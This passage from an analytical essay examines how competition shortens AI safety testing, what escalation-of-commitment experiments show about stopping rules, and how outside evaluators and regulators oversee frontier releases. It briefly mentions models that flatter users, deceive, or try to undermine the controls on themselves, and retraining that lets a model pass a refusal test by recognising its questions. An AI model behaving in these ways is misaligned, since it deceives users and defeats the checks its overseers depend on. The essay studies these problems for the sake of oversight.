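Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and the first term reduces the value of later income at the discount rate *r*. The second term is the value of a model of quality *q*, and whoever launches first gets a larger market share. Past training costs don't appear in the formula, just as they made no difference to Larkfield's choice.

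Each company wants to launch just before the other, so the launch date moves forward until launching first is worth no more than launching second. In Qi's illustrative example, where the first company gets 70% of the market, the launch happens at time 0.38. A company without rivals would wait until 2.40, and a planner who also counted the harm to society would wait until 2.64. Most of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64 therefore comes from the fear of being second, and only a little from ignoring harm to others.

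A regulator could stop the two companies from rushing by setting a minimum standard that no model can meet before time 2.64. Neither company could then gain by finishing its work sooner, so both would release at the best time for society.

Qi argued that a mandatory delay would lower the quality of released models, but Qi's own equations don't support this. Qi reasoned that if companies had to wait for a fixed period after declaring a model finished, and couldn't improve it while they waited, they would declare it finished earlier and release a worse model on the original date. In the equations, though, the wait reduces the leader's and the follower's earnings by the same proportion, so it cancels out when a company compares them. Both would finish their models when they would have without the delay and release them later, at the same quality. Qi accepts that a delay could improve quality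 if companies could keep working on their models during the wait.

The argument for minimum standards has a different weakness, which is Qi's assumption that a better model is less harmful. GPT-6 Astra was more dangerous than its predecessor because it was better at hacking, yet a standard based on overall quality would have favoured its release. A standard for AI models would have to measure dangerous abilities and safeguards directly, which is harder than Qi assumed.

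### How long a lead lasts

For about a year after its release in March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the next-longest lead was just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

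Shorter leads make launching first less valuable, but each week of waiting also uses up a larger share of the lead. OpenAI could test GPT-4 for six months and still lead for a year. If a company's model would lead for seven weeks, an extra six weeks of testing would use up most of that lead unless its rivals waited too.

The pressure comes mainly from a few close rivals. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. An American company that spent a few more weeks on testing would therefore lose its lead over another American company long before the country lost its lead over China.

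Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly a model loses its share of sales, using weekly revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in its first year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. But the market grew so rapidly that a typical frontier model still on sale a year later earned almost as much as before.

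These figures give a rough estimate of how much revenue share a company loses by delaying a release. The average weekly decline was about 7%, mostly because of rivals. If that part of the decline also applies to a finished model while it is being tested, one extra week would reduce its revenue share by about 5%, and six weeks by nearly 30%. Larkfield's fall from 50 to 20 would correspond to a delay of about 16 weeks. The Larkfield example therefore greatly exaggerates what a company loses by testing for one more week, and a company that skips that week needs to be fairly sure that the extra testing would have found little.

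OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, and big businesses with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data. The decline in a model's share also depends on how people use it. A frontier model's share halved in about nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but didn't decline in translation.

Launching first can bring lasting customers. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that most users soon stopped using a model, but that the first model to solve an important problem for them could keep them for much longer. They had built their software around that model and would have had to change the software to leave. If this is right, being first matters most for models with new abilities, which are also the models whose dangers testers know least about.

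Ordinary users may also stay with the first product they try. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI assistants, 56% of ChatGPT users had used it for more than 18 months. Those who had started with ChatGPT gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.16, compared with 2.82 among those who had tried another assistant first. But the second group had only 39 people, and they may have been harder to please. ChatGPT's early start also dates from 2022, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI gains by launching its latest model a week sooner.

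Companies that release early can still lose customers to cheaper models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled roughly 80% of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American companies handled only 23%, although people were using them more than ever.

### Whether customers punish unsafe releases

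Customers could make long testing worthwhile by leaving companies whose models cause harm. Zhang and colleagues explained demand by capability and price, so their estimates don't measure how buyers respond to a safety failure. In the Larkfield example, an accident costs the company 400, and that cost would have to exceed 1,250 for long testing to be its best choice whatever Norwick does. Lost business would have to add more than 850 to the cost, over eight times what the model could earn by launching first. For losses that large, customers would have to abandon Larkfield's other products too, and perhaps stay away for years.

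Customers would also have to notice the problem and dislike it. Users in OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update seemed to like it, so customer choice initially rewarded the fault. If someone used a model to attack a hospital, most of the victims would probably not be the AI company's customers, and investigators might never learn which model the attacker used. Safeguards can also drive customers away by interrupting legitimate work, as Astra's extra checks did. Customer pressure is therefore more likely to prevent visible faults that annoy users than rare disasters that harm other people.

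### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that described this pressure. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

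The letter describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Some signatories had the power to set launch dates, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

The letter is good evidence that senior people feel competitive pressure, but weaker evidence that they can't resist it, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training by then. Executives who blame competition for their speed are partly excusing themselves, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios. About 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed, according to a rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers.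 The letter is also about the speed of AI research, not how long companies test before a release.

Some people, including the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, disputed that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces comments in which Irving argued that the danger had become so great that continuing was irrational even for a company acting alone, and that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to stop too. Samuel Hammond, who writes on AI policy, thought that the companies felt trapped in such a dilemma and needed an agreement to escape it.

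The disagreement is largely about how much danger the companies themselves face. In the Larkfield example, Irving would be right if each company bore more than 31% of the harm, and a disaster that killed a company's employees and customers could well push its share above that. His second claim also requires that one company's caution can make the other more cautious, which never happens in that example. That claim fits better with the middle range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms may race or hold back depending on what they expect of each other.

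Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies to estimate how far one company's restraint would spread. The model covers a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the takeoff lasted 18 months when the companies raced. When all three companies limited the share of computing power they spent on research, it lasted 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to about 4%. When only one company followed the limit, its rivals slowed down only partly, and the industry got much less of the benefit.

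These figures illustrate a scenario and don't predict what will happen. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and treated it as the top of a range. On average, the contest for first place explained 65% of the extra risk from racing when the starting risk was 75%, and 44% when it was 25%. The companies' failure to count harm to one another explained the rest. The race could therefore slow if companies paid for more of the harm or if first place were less valuable, but Gan's model can't show which change would do more to lengthen the tests before a particular launch.

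## Do rules set in advance and fresh decision-makers stop projects?

A company that expects pressure in launch week could write down beforehand which test result will stop a release, or give the decision to someone who has not worked on the model. Management researchers have tested both remedies on people who were reluctant to drop a failing product. Both helped in some experiments, but neither worked reliably. AI companies rely heavily on a kind of rule that had little effect in these experiments.

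### Five remedies tested on senior executives

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) ran controlled experiments with senior executives in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. In the basic task, an executive launched a new product, later received news that made withdrawing it the right decision, and then chose whether to continue. Biyalogorsky and colleagues, who used a similar task for their valve experiment, reported that between 45% and 100% of the executives continued, depending on the condition.

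The benchmark for judging possible remedies was a control group, in which 14 of 41 executives (34%) kept a product they should have dropped. When Biyalogorsky and colleagues repeated the control condition with 20 of their own participants, eight did the same.

The researchers then tested five decision aids. Giving executives better information or having them commit at launch to a stopping rule they had written themselves did not greatly reduce their bias towards continuing. The two aids that worked better were having executives commit at launch to a rule already set for them and having a new person make the second decision. The new decision-maker was marginally less committed to the failing product. No aid reduced commitment to the control group's level.

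A rule that people write for themselves might fail because they are optimistic at launch. Suppose a manager expects a product to win 40% of its market, and the product needs 25% to make money. A minimum of 15% may look strict to that manager, but a product with 20% would meet it and still lose money. If optimism is the problem, someone else needs to choose the minimum. People might also not feel bound by a rule they made up and could change, in which case someone else needs to control changes to it.

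An earlier experiment found more support for minimum targets. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies and found that setting minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed them, was among the three most effective. The other two were making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker and judging people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. The finding about judging people on how they decided now looks doubtful. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 2021, first by following the original procedure as closely as they could and then with a stronger version.

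### When a result falls just short

A stopping rule can also make people more willing to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave a version of the valve case to MBA students in two experiments, with 128 participants in the first and 129 in the second. Some participants launched the valve and managed it for two years, while others took over the decision after that. Some were also told that the valve had to reach a minimum market share. In both experiments, its share ended up slightly below that minimum.

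| Decision-maker | Minimum share | Actual share | Continued with the rule | Continued without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched the valve | 25% | 23.75% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| New to the valve | 25% | 23.75% | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| Launched the valve | 10% | 9.5% | 65% | 60% |
| New to the valve | 10% | 9.5% | 56% | 25% |

In the first experiment, the rule nearly doubled the share of newcomers who chose to continue, and in the second it more than doubled that share. It made no statistically significant difference to the people who had launched the valve, most of whom continued anyway. Bringing in a newcomer worked well when there was no rule, but newcomers with a rule in the first experiment continued about as often as launchers without one. A company that set a rule and also brought in a newcomer could therefore lose much of the benefit of the newcomer.

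Participants who continued were overriding the rule, since the valve had missed its minimum. Liang argues that the rule gave them an easier target. Participants without a rule compared the valve's sales with the company's original ambitions and saw a large shortfall, while those with one compared 23.75% with 25% and thought the valve was nearly there. In the first experiment, participants with a rule rated the same performance as less bad, at 4.17 on a nine-point scale compared with 5.03 for those without one.

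Liang's participants made classroom decisions about an imaginary valve, and the groups were small, with about 30 people in each condition of the first experiment. Liang also tested only near misses, so a rule may still work when a product falls far below its minimum. The results may differ from those of the 1997 experiments partly because the executives in those experiments had committed themselves to their rule at launch, whereas Liang's participants were only told about theirs. Liang still recommends stopping rules, but advises companies to train newcomers to follow them.

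Near misses are likely in AI because developers can keep adjusting a model until it almost passes. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional company, requires a model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests and its latest version refuses 93%. That version lets through 7% of the requests, which is 40% more than the 5% allowed. Reviewers might be less inclined to approve the model if they see the result this way rather than as a two-point shortfall.

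Unlike the valve's managers, Larkfield could respond to a near miss by retraining the model and testing it again. Holding the release to do this would be sensible if the retraining made the model refuse dangerous requests in general. But if it mostly taught the model to recognise the test questions, Larkfield would satisfy the rule without reducing the danger much.

### How fresh a decision-maker has to be

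A new decision-maker has less reason to defend the original choice. Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that people persisted most with goals they had set themselves, less with goals assigned to them, and least with goals they had inherited, according to the review of earlier research in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026).

But a successor may identify with the person who made the first decision. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky called this "vicarious entrapment" in 2009. In their four experiments, new decision-makers tended to continue a predecessor's failing course if they felt even a loose psychological connection, such as knowing they shared a birthday, according to strategy+business. The researchers concluded that outsiders were better placed to turn a failing project around. Colleagues at an AI company have much stronger connections,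 since they usually share an employer and a mission and own a large stake in the company.

The newcomer also must not have formed an early opinion of the product, because in the valve experiment early optimism swayed even people who had not made the launch decision. An executive who has used a new model for weeks and praised it in meetings is not a fresh decision-maker, even if another executive approved the training run.

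Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, found that keeping the original decision-maker was better in some circumstances. They presented the first decision as a real option, an investment that buys the right to make a later choice once more information is available. Contrary to the usual finding, people who had made the first decision in this form saw later bad news as more negative and more important, and they persisted less than newcomers did.

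The option to cancel a model after testing can affect the initial decision to train it. Suppose Larkfield can train a model for $50 million. There is a 60% chance that the model will be worth $120 million at launch and a 40% chance that launching it will lose $30 million. If Larkfield must launch the model whatever the tests show, its expected profit is 60% × 120 − 40% × 30 − 50 = $10 million. If it can cancel a bad model after testing, its expected profit is 60% × 120 − 50 = $22 million, so more than half of the project's expected profit comes from the option to cancel.

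A manager who approved the project on those terms can cancel the model without admitting a mistake, because cancelling was part of the plan. That may help explain why the original decision-makers in the 2017 study did better, though they also knew from the start which later event to watch for. The finding matters for AI companies because replacing the chief executive for each release decision is impractical, while changing how the company approves a training run would be much easier.

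### Pictures, lists and consultants

Some remedies change neither the decision-maker nor the rule. Behrens and Ernst (2014), in *What Keeps Managers Away from a Losing Course of Action?*, tested two of them, visual aids and advice from consultants, on 137 research and development managers who were deciding whether to continue projects in a stage-gate system. Both made the managers less likely to keep funding a losing project.

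The result for visual aids seems to conflict with the finding that better information did little for senior executives. Perhaps how information is presented matters more than its quality, because managers can have accurate figures and still pay too little attention to the worst ones. Pala, Vriens and Vennix tested diagrams that showed how the causes of a project's problems affected one another. The diagrams reduced commitment to a failing course compared with no aid, but not significantly more than a plain list of the important factors did. A company might therefore get much of the benefit from a short list.

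Advice can also make people persist. In a 2022 study by Kier and colleagues, included in Nickel and colleagues' review, a team's recommendations made entrepreneurs more likely to continue with losing projects. Whether an adviser helps therefore depends on what they recommend, and one who wants the launch may give the decision-maker another reason to approve it.

### How the last mistake affects the next decision

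Managers at a gate also remember earlier projects. In their first experiment, Nickel and colleagues asked 126 managers to imagine reviewing projects for a maker of car sensors. In the scenario, the managers had recommended a new airbag sensor at two earlier gates, and the company had allocated €15.68 million to it. Launching it would cost another €3 million. The forecast annual profit was €250,000, half the company's minimum, and the sensor also missed the targets for sales and market share.

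Before deciding, each manager read about an earlier mistake with a brake sensor. Half read that they had recommended launching it and it had failed, and the others read that they had advised against launching it and a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product. The second group was more willing to fund the failing airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. The effect was fairly small, and the type of mistake and the two background factors in the analysis together explained only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

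A second experiment tested how regret affected the decisions of 176 managers. Those who had wrongly stopped a project expected to regret stopping another, which made them more likely to continue if they were strongly motivated by opportunities for gain. Those who had wrongly continued a project expected to regret doing so again, which made them more likely to stop, but only if they were not especially focused on avoiding losses.

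These experiments told participants clearly which decisions had been mistakes. When disasters are rare, an AI company may learn the wrong lesson. Suppose Larkfield holds back a model because it has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a rival releases a similar model, there is a 98% chance of no catastrophe. Larkfield's managers will then probably feel that they gave up sales for nothing, although the 2% risk may well have justified the hold. If they react as the managers in the first experiment did, they will be more willing to release the next model.

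OpenAI may have had an experience of this kind with GPT-2, which it held back in 2019 without later finding strong evidence of misuse. There is no evidence that this made OpenAI less cautious. It had the opposite experience with the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, which led it to tighten its release criteria.

### The cost of stopping good projects

A gate that stops every bad project will probably stop some good ones too. *Over and Under Commitment from Experience* notes that some studies suggest people continue too long, while others suggest they give up too early. Making managers more willing to stop corrects the first bias but worsens the second.

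The first error is easier to count. According to Nickel and colleagues, between 40% and more than 80% of the projects that firms pursue in some industries fail to meet expectations. A firm that cancels a good product may discover its mistake only when a competitor succeeds with something similar. *New product success factors* compared 47 cancelled projects with 123 that succeeded and 80 that failed, to test whether the cancelled projects resembled the failures. If they had looked more like the successes, the firms' gates would probably have been stopping the wrong projects.

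An AI company usually loses less by holding a good model than a manufacturer loses by cancelling a good product, because it can release the model later. But false alarms still cost money and can make a safety gate hard to keep in place. Suppose Larkfield builds 100 models, of which 10 are unsafe. Its test catches eight of those and wrongly flags nine of the 90 safe ones, so the company holds 17 models, more than half of them unnecessarily. If each hold costs $50 million and each unsafe release would do $1 billion of harm, the gate costs $850 million and prevents $8 billion of harm.

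Society gains a great deal from this gate, but Larkfield might not. If Larkfield bears only 10% of the harm, the gate saves it $800 million, slightly less than the gate costs. Managers who understood this would have a financial reason to loosen the test. If better testing reduced the false alarms from nine to three, the gate would cost $550 million and Larkfield would gain by keeping it. Reducing false alarms can therefore make a company more willing to obey the test when a model is dangerous.

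### The companies' own arrangements

AI companies already have something like most of these remedies, though often in a weaker form.

| Remedy in the experiments | Effect on persistence | Nearest counterpart at an AI company | Important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | Little | Capability tests and internal risk reports | Results are often ambiguous |
| Self-written rule | Little | Safety framework | The rule is public and covers many models |
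| Rule set by someone else | Reduced it, but near misses may reverse the effect | A standard the board sets and management can't change | Management usually drafts the standard |
| New decision-maker | Reduced it, though less if the newcomer feels connected to the old one | Board members, or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | They seldom make the release decision |
| Advice from consultants | Reduced it | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Leadership appoints the members |
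| First decision framed as an option | Reduced it with the same decision-maker | Approval of a training run with a later safety gate | The plan may not say what result would stop the release |

A safety framework is mainly a self-written rule, but it has two advantages over the rules in the 1997 experiments. The company publishes it, so ignoring it could be embarrassing, and writes it before most of the models it covers exist. The framework is closer to a rule set by someone else for an engineer who wants to launch a particular model, but it is still largely self-written for the chief executive, who approves it or proposes changes to it. Anthropic's framework is somewhat like an external rule because the board must approve changes, while OpenAI's leadership can approve changes itself.

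The experimental rules also set a numerical threshold, so participants could see that 23.75% was below 25%, even if many then ignored it. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk has no such threshold, so the company can release a doubtful model without openly breaking the rule.

OpenAI's advisory group is more like the consultants than a new decision-maker. The experiment with research managers is encouraging because it suggests that advisers can change decisions without a veto. But the group's members are employees who may have formed an opinion of the model long before its final tests, and they know that leadership can replace them after a year. They might still recommend a hold when the danger is obvious, but they are more likely to soften their recommendation when the evidence is mixed, which is when the chief executive most needs advice.

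The chief executive has usually backed the model since before training began, like the person who launched the valve. At both companies, the chief executive also normally makes the final decision, so neither company uses a fresh decision-maker, one of the two remedies that worked best on senior executives. A chief executive may be less attached to any one model than a product manager would be, because the company has others in preparation. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so a chief executive's earlier support does not guarantee a model's release.

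The comparison fails in a more important way when a dangerous model would be profitable. The remedies in the experiments helped people make decisions in their employer's interest, but an unbiased decision-maker might still release an unsafe model for the profit. Preventing that would take a rule the company could not easily abandon, or someone with the authority to put other people's safety above the company's profit.

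The participants also couldn't change the rules they were given, so those who wanted to continue had to break them. An AI company can amend its framework instead, so a stronger rule against overrides might lead to more amendments. A company that wants to bind itself therefore has to restrict amendments as well as exceptions.

### Changes that need not slow a release

Some improvements would take almost no time. Before the final safety tests, someone not responsible for the launch could write down the pass mark and what will happen if the model misses it. The company already has to prepare the tests, so it could do this while the model is still in training. It could also apply amendments to the framework only to models whose final tests have not begun. That would delay only models that fail the existing rule, which are the ones the rule is meant to delay.

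When a company approves a training run, it could also decide how it will respond to each possible result of the later safety test. Larkfield's plan might state that it will launch the model if it refuses at least 95% of dangerous requests, offer it only to vetted customers if it refuses between 90% and 95%, and retrain it below that. Managers would then have agreed that the launch might be held before they became attached to a date. A planned response to a near miss might also make them less tempted to treat 93% as a pass, though nobody has tested this on AI companies.

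OpenAI could use a fresher decision-maker without changing its framework, which already allows the chief executive to designate someone else to decide. The chief executive could choose an executive who has not worked on the model or promoted it, and who could read the same reports on the same day. That executive would still work for the chief executive and own shares in the company, so this would reduce personal attachment to the model more than it would reduce commercial pressure.

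The reports could begin with a one-page list of the unmet criteria and the most worrying results, including the share of dangerous requests that still succeed. After each hold, the company could record whether the extra time revealed a real problem. Managers could then see how often the criteria hold back safe models, and they would learn more from these records than from whether a rival's launch went well.

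## What changes when outsiders can stop a release?

An executive who takes over a release decision from the chief executive still works for the company that wants to sell the model. An outsider loses no revenue by waiting, and so might hold back a release that an insider would approve. Outsiders can have four powers over a release: to see the company's models and tests, to publish what they find, to delay the launch, and to forbid it. A company can grant the first two by contract and later withdraw them. The power to delay or forbid a launch usually comes from a government.

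An outsider can also have bad incentives. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional AI company, can launch a model today or spend another month removing a flaw that could cause $10 billion of harm. Launching today is worth $300 million in total, of which Larkfield gets $100 million, and Larkfield would pay for 10% of any harm. If the chance of harm is 5%, the expected harm is $500 million and Larkfield should wait, but it launches because its share of that harm is only $50 million. If the chance is 2%, the expected harm is $200 million and Larkfield should launch. An official who gets blamed for accidents but never for delays would make Larkfield wait in both cases.

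### The assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, including that the company should get time to fix problems before anyone published them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations on 16 November.

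Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project, the longest of those with a stated length. Six people will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within the access it has agreed. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

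Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the work, and it has to approve the people Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

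Transluce first takes a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. This may be the most important term, because the assessors can't stop a release themselves, but OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision.

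OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information in the public reports, but under its agreement with Apollo it can't remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

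Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks managers rushed a test would probably say less under those conditions.

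Dismissals can also make employees cautious about working with outsiders. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October, they warned the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues were now afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. The accusation may be correct, but staff who can't tell which conversations are allowed will tend to avoid them.

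OpenAI responded to criticism of its programme by saying that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Standards have at least been proposed. AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, defined four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

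The timetable limits what the assessors can do for any one release. OpenAI launched three models in September, so a four-month study will often end after the release of the model it covers. The findings may still improve the tests for later models.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports for longer, and it has found mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative response. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion from the report alone, but it agreed because later evidence showed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate such research. By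 the time of the review, customers had been using the model for about three months, so METR's finding that Anthropic had released it on inadequate evidence came too late to affect the launch.

The August report was a closer case. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR was able to read, the central estimate was just under two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

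The difference matters because one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy is AI doubling the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the true figure was 1.97, Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but readers couldn't tell how close the figure was to a doubling.

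METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

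METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic's reason is credible, since a method for speeding up research is valuable to a rival. But it also means that the company has the strongest commercial reason to hide the evidence the public most needs about a race.

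Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions, which gives an evaluator a reason to avoid displeasing them. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

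The newer agreement improved the terms in one respect by letting METR publish its overall conclusions and disclose when Anthropic had made redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and the three reviewers changed no conclusions.

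The publication of METR's report may have changed Anthropic's position. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR published the report on 5 November. The next day, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. (Cotra works at METR but was not on the project.) On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

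Anthropic might have done this anyway, since it had raised the possibility before METR published its report, and a company selling shares has legal reasons not to mislead investors. But the report gave outsiders a figure they could use to judge the company's wording. Meeting the threshold did not by itself stop a release, because Anthropic's promises to delay also depend on what its competitors are doing.

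The right to request an outside review achieves little if the people who hold it don't use it. Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz examined the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Three American interventions

The US government went further than any assessor in 2026. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out a licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that the government had created one in practice, partly because of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI.

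On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, though it did not order the company to do so. Companies may seldom refuse such requests when the government can force them to withdraw a model.

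The withdrawal proves that an outsider can stop a leading company from offering its best models. It is much weaker evidence that outsiders are better than companies at holding back unsafe models. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and the government can use them without a published safety test. The models were also already on sale, so this was a recall rather than a blocked release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without knowing the standard for passing, the public can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a danger in those 19 days, persuaded officials that there wasn't one, or reached a political settlement.

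### What California and the EU require

Neither California nor the European Union requires a company to get permission before it launches a model. California's law, SB 53, requires launch-day reports on new frontier models. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the EU, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for a report to the authorities on a model's risks and safeguards.

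OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both. Under it, the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it documents why it considers the risk acceptable. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable. It "may" consult outside experts but does not promise to do so for every model. Every six months, it will consider whether to update the EU report on its most capable models, though it need not do so if a more capable model is due within a month.

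OpenAI can also rewrite the framework. Its legal department oversees changes, and the company presents important ones to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight" rather than approval. It then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days, the same limit SB 53 sets. These rules make absorption visible but don't prevent it. Larkfield could lower its minimum refusal rate from 95% to 85% on Monday, launch on Tuesday, and explain the change four weeks later.

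California law makes it riskier for a company to override its own safety framework, because violating the framework is illegal. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company would worry more about the publicity and about lawsuits that used the violation as evidence.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. European law can delay launches, but the delays that GovAI linked to regulation mostly involved data protection law, not tests for catastrophic risk.

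| Outsider | Can see | Can publish | Can delay or forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data and staff | Conclusions, with key evidence redacted | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and transcripts | Findings on released models | No, but it reports to a board committee |
| US government | Models before release, if the company agrees | Has withheld details of its testing | Yes, through export controls |
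| California | Frameworks, release reports | Companies publish these themselves | No, but it can seek fines |
| European Commission | Risk reports on models | Companies publish summaries | It can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall |

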